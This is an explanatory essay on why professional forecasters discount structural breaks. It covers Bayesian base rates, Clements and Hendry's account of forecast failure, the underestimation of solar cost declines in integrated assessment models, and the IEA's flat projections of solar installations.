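# Why professional forecasters discount regime changes: the record in energy, food, population and economics

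## What a regime change is, and why forecasters start out doubting one

In forecasting, a regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces a quantity. It can alter the quantity's average level, its growth rate, or its response to policy. Economists also call it a structural break, or just a break. If a country's birth rate fluctuates around two children per woman for decades and then begins to fluctuate around one and a half, the process has changed. One year with unusually few births, followed by a return to the old average, is an ordinary fluctuation.

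Energy agencies, population offices, central banks and international lenders publish forecasts for years or decades ahead, and governments use them to plan power stations, pensions and budgets. Most of these forecasts show either the recent past continuing or a gradual return to a familiar norm, and as a result they have missed some large breaks. Other forecasters have predicted breaks that never came. Forecasters therefore have to decide how much to doubt the next claim that a break is coming.

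### Telling a break from a fluctuation

The difference is much easier to see afterwards. The economist James Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, sets out two views of a recession. On one of them it is only "a string of unusually bad shocks" to an economy that works the same way throughout. On the other, which Hamilton prefers, different forces take over for a time, as when falling demand and rising unemployment feed on each other. His simplest model has two regimes, one with positive average growth and one with negative, and a fixed chance each quarter of passing from one to the other. In the American quarters that the official dating committee classes as expansions, growth averaged 4.5% a year, and 95% of those quarters led into another quarter of expansion. Nobody observes the regime itself. The forecaster sees only growth, noise included, and has to infer the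 rest. (Hamilton's regimes come and go, so a recession qualifies even though it may be over within a year or two. Breaks in energy or population usually last far longer.)

The inference is harder still for series with long memory, in which a shock fades so slowly that the series can stay above or below its average for years without a break. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) points out that structural breaks and long memory are hard to tell apart in data, and that a fall in forecast accuracy does not necessarily mean the model needs changing.

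Whether something counts as a break also depends on the trend the forecaster assumed. Suppose a quantity grows by 25% a year and has just gone from 100 to 125. A forecaster who extends a straight line adds another 25 and expects 150. The outcome is 156, so the forecast is about 4% too low, an error easily put down to noise. Over ten years the same line reaches 375 while the quantity reaches 1,164, and the forecaster concludes that the trend broke along the way. A colleague who plots the series on a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth is a straight line, sees no break until growth slows, as exponential growth eventually must.

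The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry (2010) write in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* that a break is "as much a feature of the model" as of the process behind the data. Two kinds of forecasting failure can therefore look alike on a chart. In one, the process really changes, and past data may have held no hint of it. In the other, the forecaster has fitted a straight line to data that already followed a curve, and the remedy is a better trend rather than more imagination about the future.

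### Forecasts, projections and two ways of being wrong

A forecast states what its author expects to happen. A projection calculates what follows from stated assumptions, whether or not its author expects them to hold. A scenario is one of several projections published together. The IPCC (2014), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, says in its glossary that its baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy, "are not intended to be predictions of the future". They serve as a point of comparison for climate policies.

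It would be unfair to call such a calculation a failed forecast merely because governments later adopted new policies. But readers want one number, and most publications give them a central case, which is presented first and widely quoted. Once planners and investors use it as a forecast, its accuracy is worth knowing, even if it was not intended as one. A fair assessment then has to distinguish errors in the assumptions from errors in the calculation.

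A miss is a break that nobody forecast, and a false alarm is a forecast of a break that didn't happen. A forecaster can always have fewer misses by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa.

### Why a good warning sign may not be enough

A prior is the probability that a forecaster gives to an event before looking at evidence specific to the case. The natural source for a prior is the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable cases. Suppose that breaks come in 2% of years, and that a warning sign appears before 60% of breaks but also in 10% of ordinary years. If the sign has just appeared, how likely is a break?

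Many people would guess something near 60%. In a thousand years, though, there are 20 breaks, and the sign precedes 12 of them. There are also 980 ordinary years, and the sign turns up in 98 of those. So the sign appears 110 times, and a break follows 12 times:

0.02 × 0.60 / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.012 / 0.110 ≈ 11%

The sign is good evidence because it multiplies the odds of a break by six, but the odds started so low that this only raises them from 1:49 to 6:49. A second sign of the same quality, independent of the first, would bring the probability to about 42%, and a third to about 82%. Hamilton's model uses the same rule, Bayes's law, to update the probability of a recession with each new growth figure.

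Over those thousand years, a forecaster who never forecasts a break is wrong 20 times. One who forecasts a break whenever the sign appears is wrong 106 times, with 98 false alarms and 8 misses. On these numbers, doubt is the more accurate policy, and that is enough to explain it, though forecasters may also have career reasons for staying close to the consensus.

Ignoring the sign may still be the worse choice. Heeding it avoids 12 misses but adds 98 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than about eight times as much damage as a false alarm. Missing a famine or a banking collapse might well do that much damage.

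These results depend on the 2% prior, which was assumed for the arithmetic; the real frequency of breaks varies by field. With a prior of 10%, the same sign would imply a 40% probability of a break. Often there is no record from which to estimate a base rate. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, observe that recessions at least form a sequence, which forecasters can search for early-warning signals, while many rare events belong to no sequence. Their examples are two British laws of the 1980s that changed the rules for banks and building societies. The prior for such events is a judgement, so two competent people can read the same evidence and reach very different probabilities.

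### What a central case can leave out

Suppose growth next year will be about 2% if there is no break and about −6% if there is one, and the chance of a break, given the warning sign, is 11%. The most likely outcome is still 2%, and the median is only slightly lower, so a forecaster who publishes 2% as the central case has made no mistake.

The mean, which weights each outcome by its probability, is 1.1%. Growth will probably not be near 1.1%, but that is the right figure for someone budgeting over many such years. A finance minister who wants to know the risk of a slump needs a third number, the 11%, and cannot work it out from the other two.

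As Hendry and Clements say, the right choice among these forecasts depends on the forecast's purpose, and specifically on how much errors of different sizes harm the user. The median is best if the harm grows in proportion to the error, and the mean is best if it grows with the square of the error, so that one large mistake is worse than several small ones. Hamilton's model forecasts the mean, which averages the outcomes expected in expansion and recession, weighted by the probability of each.

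This defence of the central case needs care for two reasons. First, the chance of a break grows with the horizon. If each year carries an independent 2% chance of a break, the chance of at least one is 18% over ten years and 51% over thirty-five. A smooth path that runs thirty-five years ahead is therefore more likely than not to be broken somewhere, even though no particular break, with its own date and direction, is likely enough to include in the forecast. Second, the ranges around the central case tend to omit breaks too. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, explain that the standard methods count only the uncertainty that forecasters can calculate, which comes from estimating the model and from future shocks of the usual sort. These ranges are too narrow where unforeseen shifts occur from time to time.

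### Clements and Hendry on forecast failure

A forecaster who misses a break before it happens can be forgiven, but one who keeps missing it for years afterwards is harder to excuse. Clements and Hendry have the best-known explanation of how this happens.

They use the term forecast failure only for forecasts that turn out significantly less accurate than the model's past fit, or its earlier record, gave reason to expect. Poor forecasts of a volatile series that nobody could forecast well do not count. Forecast failure is often blamed on a badly specified model, imprecise estimates or too many variables. These problems do reduce accuracy, but they did so in the past as well, so they cannot explain why performance suddenly gets worse. The main cause, in their account, is a location shift, which is a change in the average around which the series moves.

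In one of their simulations, they took a small two-variable model and changed all the intercepts and feedback coefficients by 30 to 100 times the typical size of a shock, while holding the long-run averages fixed. The series looked almost identical to the original. When they moved only the long-run averages, by three times the typical shock, the series changed drastically.

The mechanism fits in one equation, a form that Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, also use:

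y(t) = m + r(y(t−1) − m) + noise

In this example, y is the quantity being forecast, m is its long-run average, and r is the share of any gap between y and m that remains a year later. We set r at 0.5. After a long time at 2, m falls to 0, but the forecaster keeps using 2. The table tracks the average outcome alongside two one-year-ahead forecasts, one from the old model and a no-change forecast that repeats the latest value. Errors are outcome minus forecast.

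| Year after the shift | Average outcome | Old-model forecast | Error | No-change forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.125 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Long run | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The old-model forecasts come down because they start from the latest data, but they settle at 1 while the outcome averages 0, so the error is −1 every year. Castle and colleagues show that, in general, a shift in the average adds (1 − r^h) × (new m − old m) to the error of a forecast made h years ahead. The error therefore grows with the horizon, to −1.5 at two years and −1.94 at five. On a chart, each new five-year forecast starts from the current low value and curves back up towards 2, while the data stay low. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer policy questions,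 uses official five-year forecasts of British productivity to illustrate the problem.

Clements and Hendry give a real example from Britain. In 1984 banks began to pay interest on ordinary current accounts, which gave people reason to hold far more money in them. A model fitted to data from 1964 to mid-1985, whose money equation had been stable for almost a decade, forecast falls in the inflation-adjusted stock of such money during its fastest rise on record. Nearly all the outcomes over the next four years lay outside the model's 95% ranges. The model had no term for the new interest rate, and including one would have removed the break.

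The no-change forecast does no better in the year of the shift, since it contains no information about the coming shift either. After that its error halves each year. Clements and Hendry say such a device "does not really 'forecast'" but tracks outcomes after the event. Its drawback is that the latest value includes last year's random shocks, which a no-change forecast carries forward. With r at 0.5 and no shift, its average squared error is a third larger than that of the correct model one year ahead, and twice as large at long horizons. After the shift in the table, the no-change forecast eventually does better one year ahead than a forecaster still using the wrong average, but only if the typical shock is smaller than about 1.7. In a noisier series, it does worse.

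The evidence from practice is mixed, roughly as this would suggest. Clements and Hendry report a comparison by three Norwegian economists between the Norwegian central bank's model and very simple extrapolations. Over a single span of twelve quarters, the bank's model did best. When the economists split the same span into three and made new forecasts at the start of each part, a simple extrapolation did best, because it had more chances to start after a shift. Hendry and Clements also cite work by James Stock and Mark Watson in which no-change forecasts did relatively poorly.

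Many forecasters compromise by keeping their model and correcting its forecasts for its latest errors. This helps after a shift in the average, but it assumes errors will persist, and a break can end that persistence too. In the simulations reported in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), correction cut the average squared error by about 40% after a break that made the simulated series more persistent, but raised it by 11% to 21% after a break that made the series less persistent.

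"No change" is also ambiguous. It can mean the same level as last year or the same growth as last year, and for a quantity that grows by 25% a year, the two forecasts soon differ widely. The forecasting method that Clements and Hendry study most closely repeats the latest change rather than the latest level.

### The cases

The record below covers seven subjects. The fall in the cost of solar power and the growth in its installation come first, because the published central forecasts for both missed in the same direction for years. Nuclear power and the famines forecast in the 1960s are mainly false alarms. The forecasts of births and lifespans, and those of recessions, include both missed changes and false alarms. Growth from artificial intelligence is still disputed.

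Collecting only the misses would have been easier, since people remember the expert who did not see a break coming, but it would give the wrong answer. In the earlier example of a thousand years with 20 breaks, a historian who studied only those 20 would give the forecaster who followed the warning sign a score of 12 and the one who never expected a break a score of zero. The historian would not count the 98 false alarms.

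## Solar power costs, 2010 to 2020: why projected costs fell too slowly

In 2014 the AMPERE comparison project published scenarios from nine modelling teams. The teams used integrated assessment models, which model the economy, energy system and climate together and supply many of the long-run scenarios in IPCC reports. Of these scenarios, 2,905 gave a rate at which the investment cost of solar power systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) compared those rates with the actual fall in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. Costs fell by 15% a year, whereas the mean projected fall was 2.6% a year and every projection was below 6%.

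The gap looks larger when the annual rates are compounded over the decade. If a solar system cost $100 in 2010, the average projected decline of 2.6% a year would have brought it to about $77 in 2020. The most optimistic projection, a decline of less than 6% a year, would have left it above $54. The actual decline of 15% a year brought it to about $20.

Some of that fall had already happened when the project published. In 2020 dollars, the world average cost fell from about $4,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2011 to $2,400 in 2014. The International Energy Agency also projected costs well above those observed, and its projections of solar installations were too low.

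### Wright's law

Most of these models did contain a rule for falling costs. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as manufacturers gained experience. Wright's law generalises this: a technology's unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. As a formula,

cost = c₀ × (Z / Z₀)^(−w)

where Z is everything produced so far, c₀ is the cost when cumulative production was Z₀, and w measures how strongly cost responds. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For solar electricity Way and colleagues estimate w at 0.319, which makes each doubling cut the cost by about 20%.

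Suppose the cost of a solar panel falls by 20% each time the total number made doubles. If a panel costs $100 when the industry has made 1,000, it costs $80 at 2,000, $64 at 4,000 and $51 at 8,000. The first doubling took 1,000 more panels and the third took 4,000, so costs keep falling at the same annual rate only if production keeps growing by a constant percentage. Solar production did grow like that, with energy output rising by an average of 44% a year over three decades. Ten years at that pace is a little over five doublings, which would leave 31% of the starting cost, equivalent to a fall of 11% a year.

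That calculation is rough, because the 20% describes the cost of electricity rather than equipment and comes from data up to 2020. Still, 11% is nearly twice the rate in the fastest of the 2,905 projections. How did modellers who used Wright's law get 2.6%?

### Floor costs and limits on deployment

Wright's law can cause problems in a model that looks for the cheapest energy system. Suppose coal power costs 60 and solar costs 100, with the cost of solar falling by 20% per doubling. Solar becomes cheaper than coal after 2.3 doublings. Many of these models assume perfect foresight, so they use future costs as if planners already knew them. The cheapest plan may then be to build a great deal of solar early, at a loss, to bring the later savings forward. Because each purchase makes the next one cheaper and nothing in the calculation slows the switch, the modelled energy system can change faster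 than anyone could build the factories and power lines.

Modellers therefore limited how fast deployment could grow and set a floor cost, below which the technology's cost could not fall in the model. They also had a computational reason for these constraints. When cost and deployment feed back on each other, a model can have several competing solutions, and standard methods may not find the best one.

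A deployment limit slows the projected fall in costs by reducing the number of doublings, and a floor slows it by reducing the effect of each doubling. The floor often has this effect long before the cost gets near it, because modellers commonly let only the part of the cost above the floor decline. In an invented example with a starting cost of 100, a floor of 40 and a 20% learning rate, five doublings reduce the cost to 60, compared with 33 under unrestricted Wright's law. If a deployment limit also allows only two doublings, the cost falls only to 78. A modeller can therefore accept a realistic learning rate and still arrive close to the average projection of 77.

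Way and colleagues collected the floors that modellers had used and set them against observed costs. A selection, in 2020 dollars per kilowatt:

| Year published | Model | Floor cost | World average cost that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | MESSAGE | 1,784 | 17,038 |
| 2000 | POLES | 2,498 | 13,465 |
| 2009 | TIMES-G5 | 3,123 | 5,112 |
| 2014 | POLES (higher of two) | 2,626 | 2,393 |
| 2017 | GCAM | 1,995 | 1,432 |
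| 2020 | REMIND | 491 | 883 |

The 2014 and 2017 floors in the table were above the average cost when they were published. Of the 22 floors in the full list, 10 were above the average cost in 2020, and 17 were above the cost at the cheap end of the market that year (the 5th percentile, $572). The other five all date from 2016 or later. Modellers generally lowered their floors over time, presumably because costs had fallen below the old ones, but they explained little about how they chose the new values. Way and colleagues found no hard evidence for any of the floors. One early paper attributed its floors to its authors' "own expert judgement".

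Some technologies do have a cost floor. A coal power station cannot produce electricity for less than the price of its coal, and biofuel has to compete with food for land. Baumgärtner (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, argues that material costs probably set some floors, and finds that wind power may soon reach its floor while solar will probably get cheaper still. For solar, modellers guessed the level of the floor and then mistakenly treated the guess as a fact about the technology.

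Cost floors and deployment limits may not explain the whole gap between projected and actual costs. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, an article by energy modellers, also calls the floor cost a crucial parameter, but adds that models assumed costs for solar's competitors that were too low. In a least-cost model, that would have reduced solar deployment and therefore the cost reductions that come from deployment.

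### Putting an error range on Wright's law

Used on its own, Wright's law gives a single number, with no indication of how wrong it might be. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, turned it into a probabilistic forecast. Their version describes changes from year to year:

change in log cost = −w × (change in log cumulative production) + noise

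The noise accumulates, so a run of bad years can push costs away from the curve permanently. The forecaster also has to estimate w from limited data, and any error in w grows with the horizon. If production grows steadily, the expected squared error of a forecast h years ahead is approximately

σ² × (h + h²/m)

where σ is the typical size of the yearly noise and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate w. The first term in the brackets comes from future noise and the second from not knowing w exactly. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the terms are 10 and 20, so most of the uncertainty is about the slope. With 40 yearly changes they are 10 and 2.5.

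For solar, Way and colleagues had 44 yearly changes and a σ of 0.111. If we allow for some persistence in the noise, as they do, the 95% range ten years ahead runs from about 0.4 to 2.4 times the central forecast. That range is wide, but it includes the possibility that costs rise.

A backtest checks such a range by applying the method to past data, using only what was known at the time. Lafond and colleagues estimated w for each technology from a six-year window, forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, then moved the window and repeated this. They then compared the size of the errors with what the formula had predicted. Farmer and Lafond (2015) had already done the same for 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using a simpler rule, a generalised form of Moore's law in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. According to Way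 and colleagues, the evidence covers 50 technologies and about 6,000 forecasts, and the size of the errors closely matched the prediction at all horizons up to 20 years.

The six thousand forecasts contain less information than the same number of independent forecasts would, because forecasts for the same technology overlap and tend to be wrong together. Lafond and colleagues accounted for this by simulating many artificial datasets with the same structure. They had no similar correction for the choice of technologies. Their 51 came from a set already selected for significant improvement, taken mostly from published experience curves, and chemicals made up a large part of that set. The backtest supports extrapolating the cost of a technology that has already been getting cheaper, but it cannot be used to predict which other technologies will start getting cheaper.

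A forecast made in advance is better evidence than any backtest. Way and colleagues cite a forecast published in 2010 that used the simple form of Wright's law to predict solar costs in 2020. It was far more accurate than any projection made at the time by the International Energy Agency or the integrated assessment teams.

### Whether the 2010s were a break at all

In Lafond and colleagues' data, the price of solar modules (the panels themselves) fell by an average of 11% a year over 41 years, and the typical deviation in a single year was about 15%. Over ten years, deviations of that size compound to a standard deviation of around 50% in log terms. A fall of 15% a year for a decade beats the long-run trend by about 40% on the same scale, which is less than one standard deviation.

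By this measure, the trend in solar costs continued through the 2010s, somewhat faster than usual, with no regime change. The break was in the average projection, in which the decline suddenly slowed from 11% a year to 2.6%. The comparison is inexact because complete systems include much besides modules and the module data cover part of the decade. But it fits Clements and Hendry's point that a break is partly a feature of the forecaster's model. The modelling teams needed a good reason to project such a slowdown.

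Solar costs rose for a time in the mid-2000s, when key inputs were scarce. Forecasters who gave most weight to those years may have concluded that the easy cost reductions had already been made.

### Expert judgement against statistical methods

Expert surveys are the usual alternative to extrapolation. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared the two methods for six energy technologies that had both past expert forecasts and cost data. They used Wright's law and the constant-percentage rule to produce forecasts from various past dates, then checked these and the experts' forecasts against the costs observed in 2019. The statistical ranges contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the statistical medians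 were closer to it.

However, all the methods underestimated progress in almost all cases. The four researchers suggest that policy and market forces had changed the energy sector as a whole. If so, something closer to a real break occurred and affected several technologies at once, which a statistical method that treats each technology separately cannot account for. Six technologies and one target year are also a small sample, and Way helped develop the method that did best.

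Asking experts about a technology's design may produce better cost forecasts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much they must be customised. The researchers used the record of similar technologies to convert these ratings into learning rates. For solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

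### The case for the modellers

Not one of the project's 2,905 scenarios, which included ambitious climate targets, had solar costs falling by even 6% a year. This weakens the modellers' reply that their scenarios were never forecasts, and that stronger climate policies than they assumed might explain cheaper solar. Way and colleagues conclude that it would have been a bad idea to treat the projections even as forecasts of what would happen if the assumed policies were adopted.

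A better argument for cautious forecasts is that most technologies show no lasting fall in cost. In American data from 1958 to 2011, price changes for manufactured goods cluster around zero after inflation, with a few outliers such as computers. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that past estimates were too pessimistic about offshore wind but too optimistic about nuclear power, where costs rose. A strong prior against steep cost declines is reasonable for a new technology with no record. But forecasters in 2010 had more than thirty years of data on solar, and they should have given it more weight than the average for other technologies.

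Wright's law also requires the forecaster to know future production. Lafond and colleagues supplied the actual figures in their backtests, whereas an integrated assessment team had to work out deployment and cost together, which is much harder. But the actual figures gave Wright's law only a small advantage in the backtests. The constant-percentage rule, which needs no production figures, did almost as well because production growth was usually so steady that the two rules gave nearly the same answer.

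Wright's law is also difficult to use to justify a policy, because cost can fall as cumulative production rises even if production has no effect on cost. If cost fell by 10% a year for unrelated reasons, and demand grew by 20% a year plus another 1% for every 1% fall in price, an analyst who plotted cost against cumulative production would still find a learning rate of a little over 20% per doubling. Way and colleagues cite a study of American military output in the Second World War, when the government ordered equipment because it needed it, not because it was cheap. That study attributed about half of the fall in costs to production and half to a general trend. The distinction doesn't matter for forecasting as long as production and cost keep moving together, but it does matter when a government wants to know how much an extra subsidy would lower costs.

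Estimates of the learning rate also vary. Gambhir and colleagues reproduce estimates for solar from 13 studies that range from 10% to 47% per doubling, depending on the data and period. After five doublings, the lowest rate leaves 59% of the original cost and the highest leaves 4%. A modeller in 2010 who wanted a cautious rate could have found a credible source for one. *The structure of technological learning*, which studies equipment for making hydrogen, adds that forecasters can get very different results from the same learning rate, depending for instance on whether they assume that experience in one region lowers costs in another.

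### Whether cost projections have improved

An American study from about 2012 projected that large solar plants would cost roughly $2,500 per kilowatt in 2050. Such plants cost $1,000 per kilowatt in 2022, according to one of the researchers involved, who appears in *A Decade of Transformation*, a video from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The laboratory's later projections for 2050 fell from $1,500 in its 2015 edition to $700 in 2024, though actual solar costs kept changing too.

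*Are we too pessimistic?* (2025), by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, is the broadest recent check. It compares market data with 40 studies and more than 150 scenarios, all from 2020 or later. Most projections now start from the right present-day cost, unlike many earlier ones. But the studies' average projections for 2050 ranged from $160 to $630 per kilowatt, although large solar plants already cost about $500 per kilowatt on average worldwide by the end of 2023. Most of the projected curves flatten after 2030.

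Projected costs fell too slowly partly because modellers reused old figures. One projection for Europe took its costs from an earlier study, which had taken them from another, and the researchers suspect that the original figures date from 2015. Only a handful of the 40 studies explained how they had forecast costs. In pv magazine's *The future arrived early*, several of the same researchers write that learning rates have been fairly stable and that modellers mostly assume too few doublings of cumulative capacity. If they are right, the limit on deployment has remained in the models after the worst of the cost floors were dropped.

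The evidence of continuing pessimism should be discounted somewhat. The $500 is a world average, and American plants cost much more, so a projection of $700 for the United States in 2050 is less strange than it looks. The pattern also differs by technology. Projections for offshore wind were close to actual costs, and electricity from rooftop solar cost more than even the highest projections. According to pv magazine, none of the 40 studies predicted the plunge in solar prices after 2022, which followed a collapse in the price of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels. Such a fall partly reflects market conditions, and some of it could reverse.

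Overcorrection is now also a risk. Woodwell Climate (2026), an American research centre, reports that solar prices fell by 14% a year over the past decade, while forecasts still typically assume minor improvements. Its own scenario extends the declines of the past 15 years to 2050. At 14% a year, the price in 2050 would be less than 3% of today's. Wright's law does not support assuming a constant annual rate for that long. Once solar supplies a large share of the world's energy, its production can no longer grow by 44% a year, so each doubling takes longer and costs fall more slowly, even if the learning rate never changes.

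## Solar installations in the International Energy Agency's outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body that mainly advises developed countries. Its member governments founded it in 1974, after the first oil crisis, to coordinate their response to supply shortages. Two of its annual publications cover solar power. The *World Energy Outlook* contains several scenarios that run for decades, each with its own assumptions about government policy. A separate report on renewable energy covers about the next five years, and the agency calls that one a forecast.

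For many years, the IEA expected no growth in annual additions, the solar capacity that the world installs each year, in its main projections. The modellers who underestimated how fast solar costs would fall had still expected a decline.

### Hoekstra's chart

The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made this pattern famous with a chart that he updated for several years. One line shows the solar capacity installed each year, and it climbs ever more steeply. The other lines show the projections from each edition of the *World Energy Outlook*. Each starts from a point on the first line and stays nearly flat. Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised the starting point in each edition to match the latest data, then held annual additions at about that level. The main scenario in the 2017 and 2018 editions had additions of around 100 gigawatts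 (GW) a year for two decades. The IEA counted 605 GW of additions worldwide in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

The five-year reports, which cover all renewables together, had the same problem. Evans (2016) compared four editions in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* After record additions of 153 GW in 2015, the agency forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. But according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), 2025 was the 23rd record year in a row for renewable additions, so each of those three years must have exceeded 153 GW.

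The agency later raised its forecasts substantially, but they were still too low. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) tracks the forecast for 2022 to 2026 through three editions, from 1,092 GW to 1,496 GW and then to about 1,920 GW. The world added 800 GW of renewables in 2025, 16% more than in 2024, for a total of about 1,490 GW in those two years alone.

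| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year report, 2015 | 124 GW of renewables in 2016 | More than 153 GW |
| Five-year report, 2016 | 131 GW of renewables in 2018 | More than 153 GW |
| *World Energy Outlook*, 2017 and 2018 | About 100 GW of solar a year until 2040 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| Five-year report, 2020 | 1,092 GW of renewables over 2022–2026 | About 1,490 GW in 2024 and 2025 alone |

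Even the 1,920 GW came a year early. REN21, a renewable energy network, considers 407 GW the lowest plausible estimate of solar additions in 2023. Adding that to the 1,490 GW gives almost 1,900 GW, without counting the wind turbines built in 2023 or any capacity added in 2022.

### A flat line as a forecast of a break

A flat line assumes that annual additions stop growing, although it looks like a cautious forecast in which nothing changes. Additions grew by about 29% a year between 2018 and 2025, from 100 GW to 605 GW. On a logarithmic scale, the actual additions would look much closer to a straight line, and each of the agency's projections would bend sharply away from it at the first forecast year.

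In edition after edition, the agency was therefore forecasting a break, the sudden end of exponential growth, that did not come. By the definitions used for the other cases, these forecasts were false alarms, although critics usually describe them as a failure to foresee change.

Koomey also points out that holding annual additions flat is inconsistent with the fall in cost those additions would cause. Suppose the world has 500 GW of solar, roughly the total at the end of 2018, and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years. The total reaches 2,500 GW, which is 2.3 doublings. If each doubling lowers the cost by 20%, solar ends up about 40% cheaper. A forecaster who holds additions flat needs to explain why buyers would keep buying the same amount every year as the price falls. There are possible explanations, such as a lack of room on the grid, but they would normally take effect gradually, and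 the agency's projected additions went flat at once.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, of LUT University in Finland, studied all the outlooks published from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that the agency's projections of the world's total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it badly underestimated solar power. The highest annual solar additions they found in any scenario were 657 GW, projected for 2040 in the 2022 edition's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050. That is only 9% more than the IEA's count of additions in 2025.

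The same habit may explain both success in forecasting total demand and failure in forecasting solar. World energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). If it grew at that rate for ten years, a forecast of no growth would be 12% too low. For something growing by 29% a year, the same forecast would be 92% too low. A good record on total demand is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict a fast-growing technology.

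### The rule against assuming new policies

The usual defence of the agency is that it was never trying to predict solar growth. Michael Levi, in *Why We Fail to Correctly Project Renewable Energy Growth*, points out that governments had asked the IEA and its American counterpart, the Energy Information Administration, to model a future with unchanged policies. Renewables then grew because policies changed. His evidence is American wind power, where installations fell close to zero in each year that a federal tax credit expired. The official projections assumed there would be no credit.

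Later events support Levi on the importance of policy. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie raised its forecast for 2021 to 2024 by 17% when the United States extended its solar tax credits by two years at the end of 2020. The IEA attributed its large revision in 2022 to new policies that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A forecaster who must leave out future laws will miss their effects, and that part of the error does not show poor judgement.

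The rule cannot explain the whole error, though. The main scenario in the 2017 and 2018 outlooks assumed that governments would renew existing policies when they expired. Solar had grown very fast under those policies, and Koomey asks why it should stop growing if they stayed in place. (A subsidy with a fixed budget might produce such a result, but many solar subsidies did not work that way, and a fixed budget buys more panels each year as the price falls.)

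Assuming stronger climate policies did not remove much of the error either. Both editions included a Sustainable Development Scenario with such policies, in which annual additions reached around 200 GW by 2040. That was about twice the figure in the main scenario, but only a third of what the world installed in 2025. If missing policies were the main source of error, this scenario should have been much closer to actual installations.

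The five-year reports are even harder to defend on these grounds, because the agency intended their numbers as forecasts. In 2022 it described its change to them as the "largest ever upward revision of IEA's renewable power forecast". Readers can therefore fairly judge the numbers as forecasts, and they were too low for years.

The rule may have partly shaped the five-year reports anyway. Breyer told Evans that the agency took a conservative approach to future policy changes. From 2015 the agency also published an "accelerated case", in which governments improved their policies on grids and finance. In the 2016 edition, this case was 29% higher than the main forecast. Paolo Frankl, who headed the agency's renewables division, told journalists that flat growth was not the only possibility, but the main forecast still showed it.

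### Costs, models and loyalties

High cost assumptions may also help explain the IEA's low projections. Breyer said in 2016 that the agency's capital cost figures were 20% to 30% too high. Tim Buckley of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group, expected the cost of solar systems to keep falling by 5% to 10% a year, while the IEA assumed 4%. A decline of 4% a year reduces the cost by 18% over five years, whereas the actual decline of 15% a year during the 2010s reduced it by 56%.

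Assumptions like these, and the floor costs in many models, would certainly reduce projected installations. But the agency expected additions to stay flat or fall even though it expected solar to get slowly cheaper. High cost assumptions can explain a forecast of 10% annual growth when the true figure was 29%, but they do not easily explain a forecast of no growth.

Koomey suspects that limits inside the IEA's model explain the error. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and modellers often cap their share of electricity to represent the difficulty of running a grid on them. In the Energy Information Administration's model, he and his colleagues once found three layers of such caps, which held back wind power even when the researchers added a high carbon tax. That model dates from around 1999 and belongs to a different agency, so it shows how the error can arise but not that the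 IEA made it. A cap on solar's share should also matter little while the share is small, and Koomey admits he cannot see why a cap would take effect in the first year.

The journalist David Roberts, whose argument Levi summarises, had a more general explanation. Renewable technology changes quickly and much of it comes in small units with many owners, and energy modellers are bad at representing both. They may have learned the wrong habits from older fuels. Developers announce a coal or nuclear plant years before it opens, so a list of known projects is a reasonable guide to the next five years. Most of the solar panels installed five years from now will be for projects that nobody has proposed yet. A forecaster who relied on such a list would predict that additions tail off after a year or two, which is roughly the shape of the five-year forecasts of 2013 to 2016.

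The economist Paul Krugman suggested that fossil fuel interests had captured the energy experts in ways "both crude and subtle". Levi replied that the renewable industry had made the same mistake. In 2000 the European Wind Energy Association predicted that Europe would have 50 GW of wind power by 2010, and two years later it raised this to 75 GW. Europe had 84 GW by 2012. In 2002 a leading industry analyst predicted that the annual solar market would grow by 1 GW by 2010, but it reached 17 GW that year.

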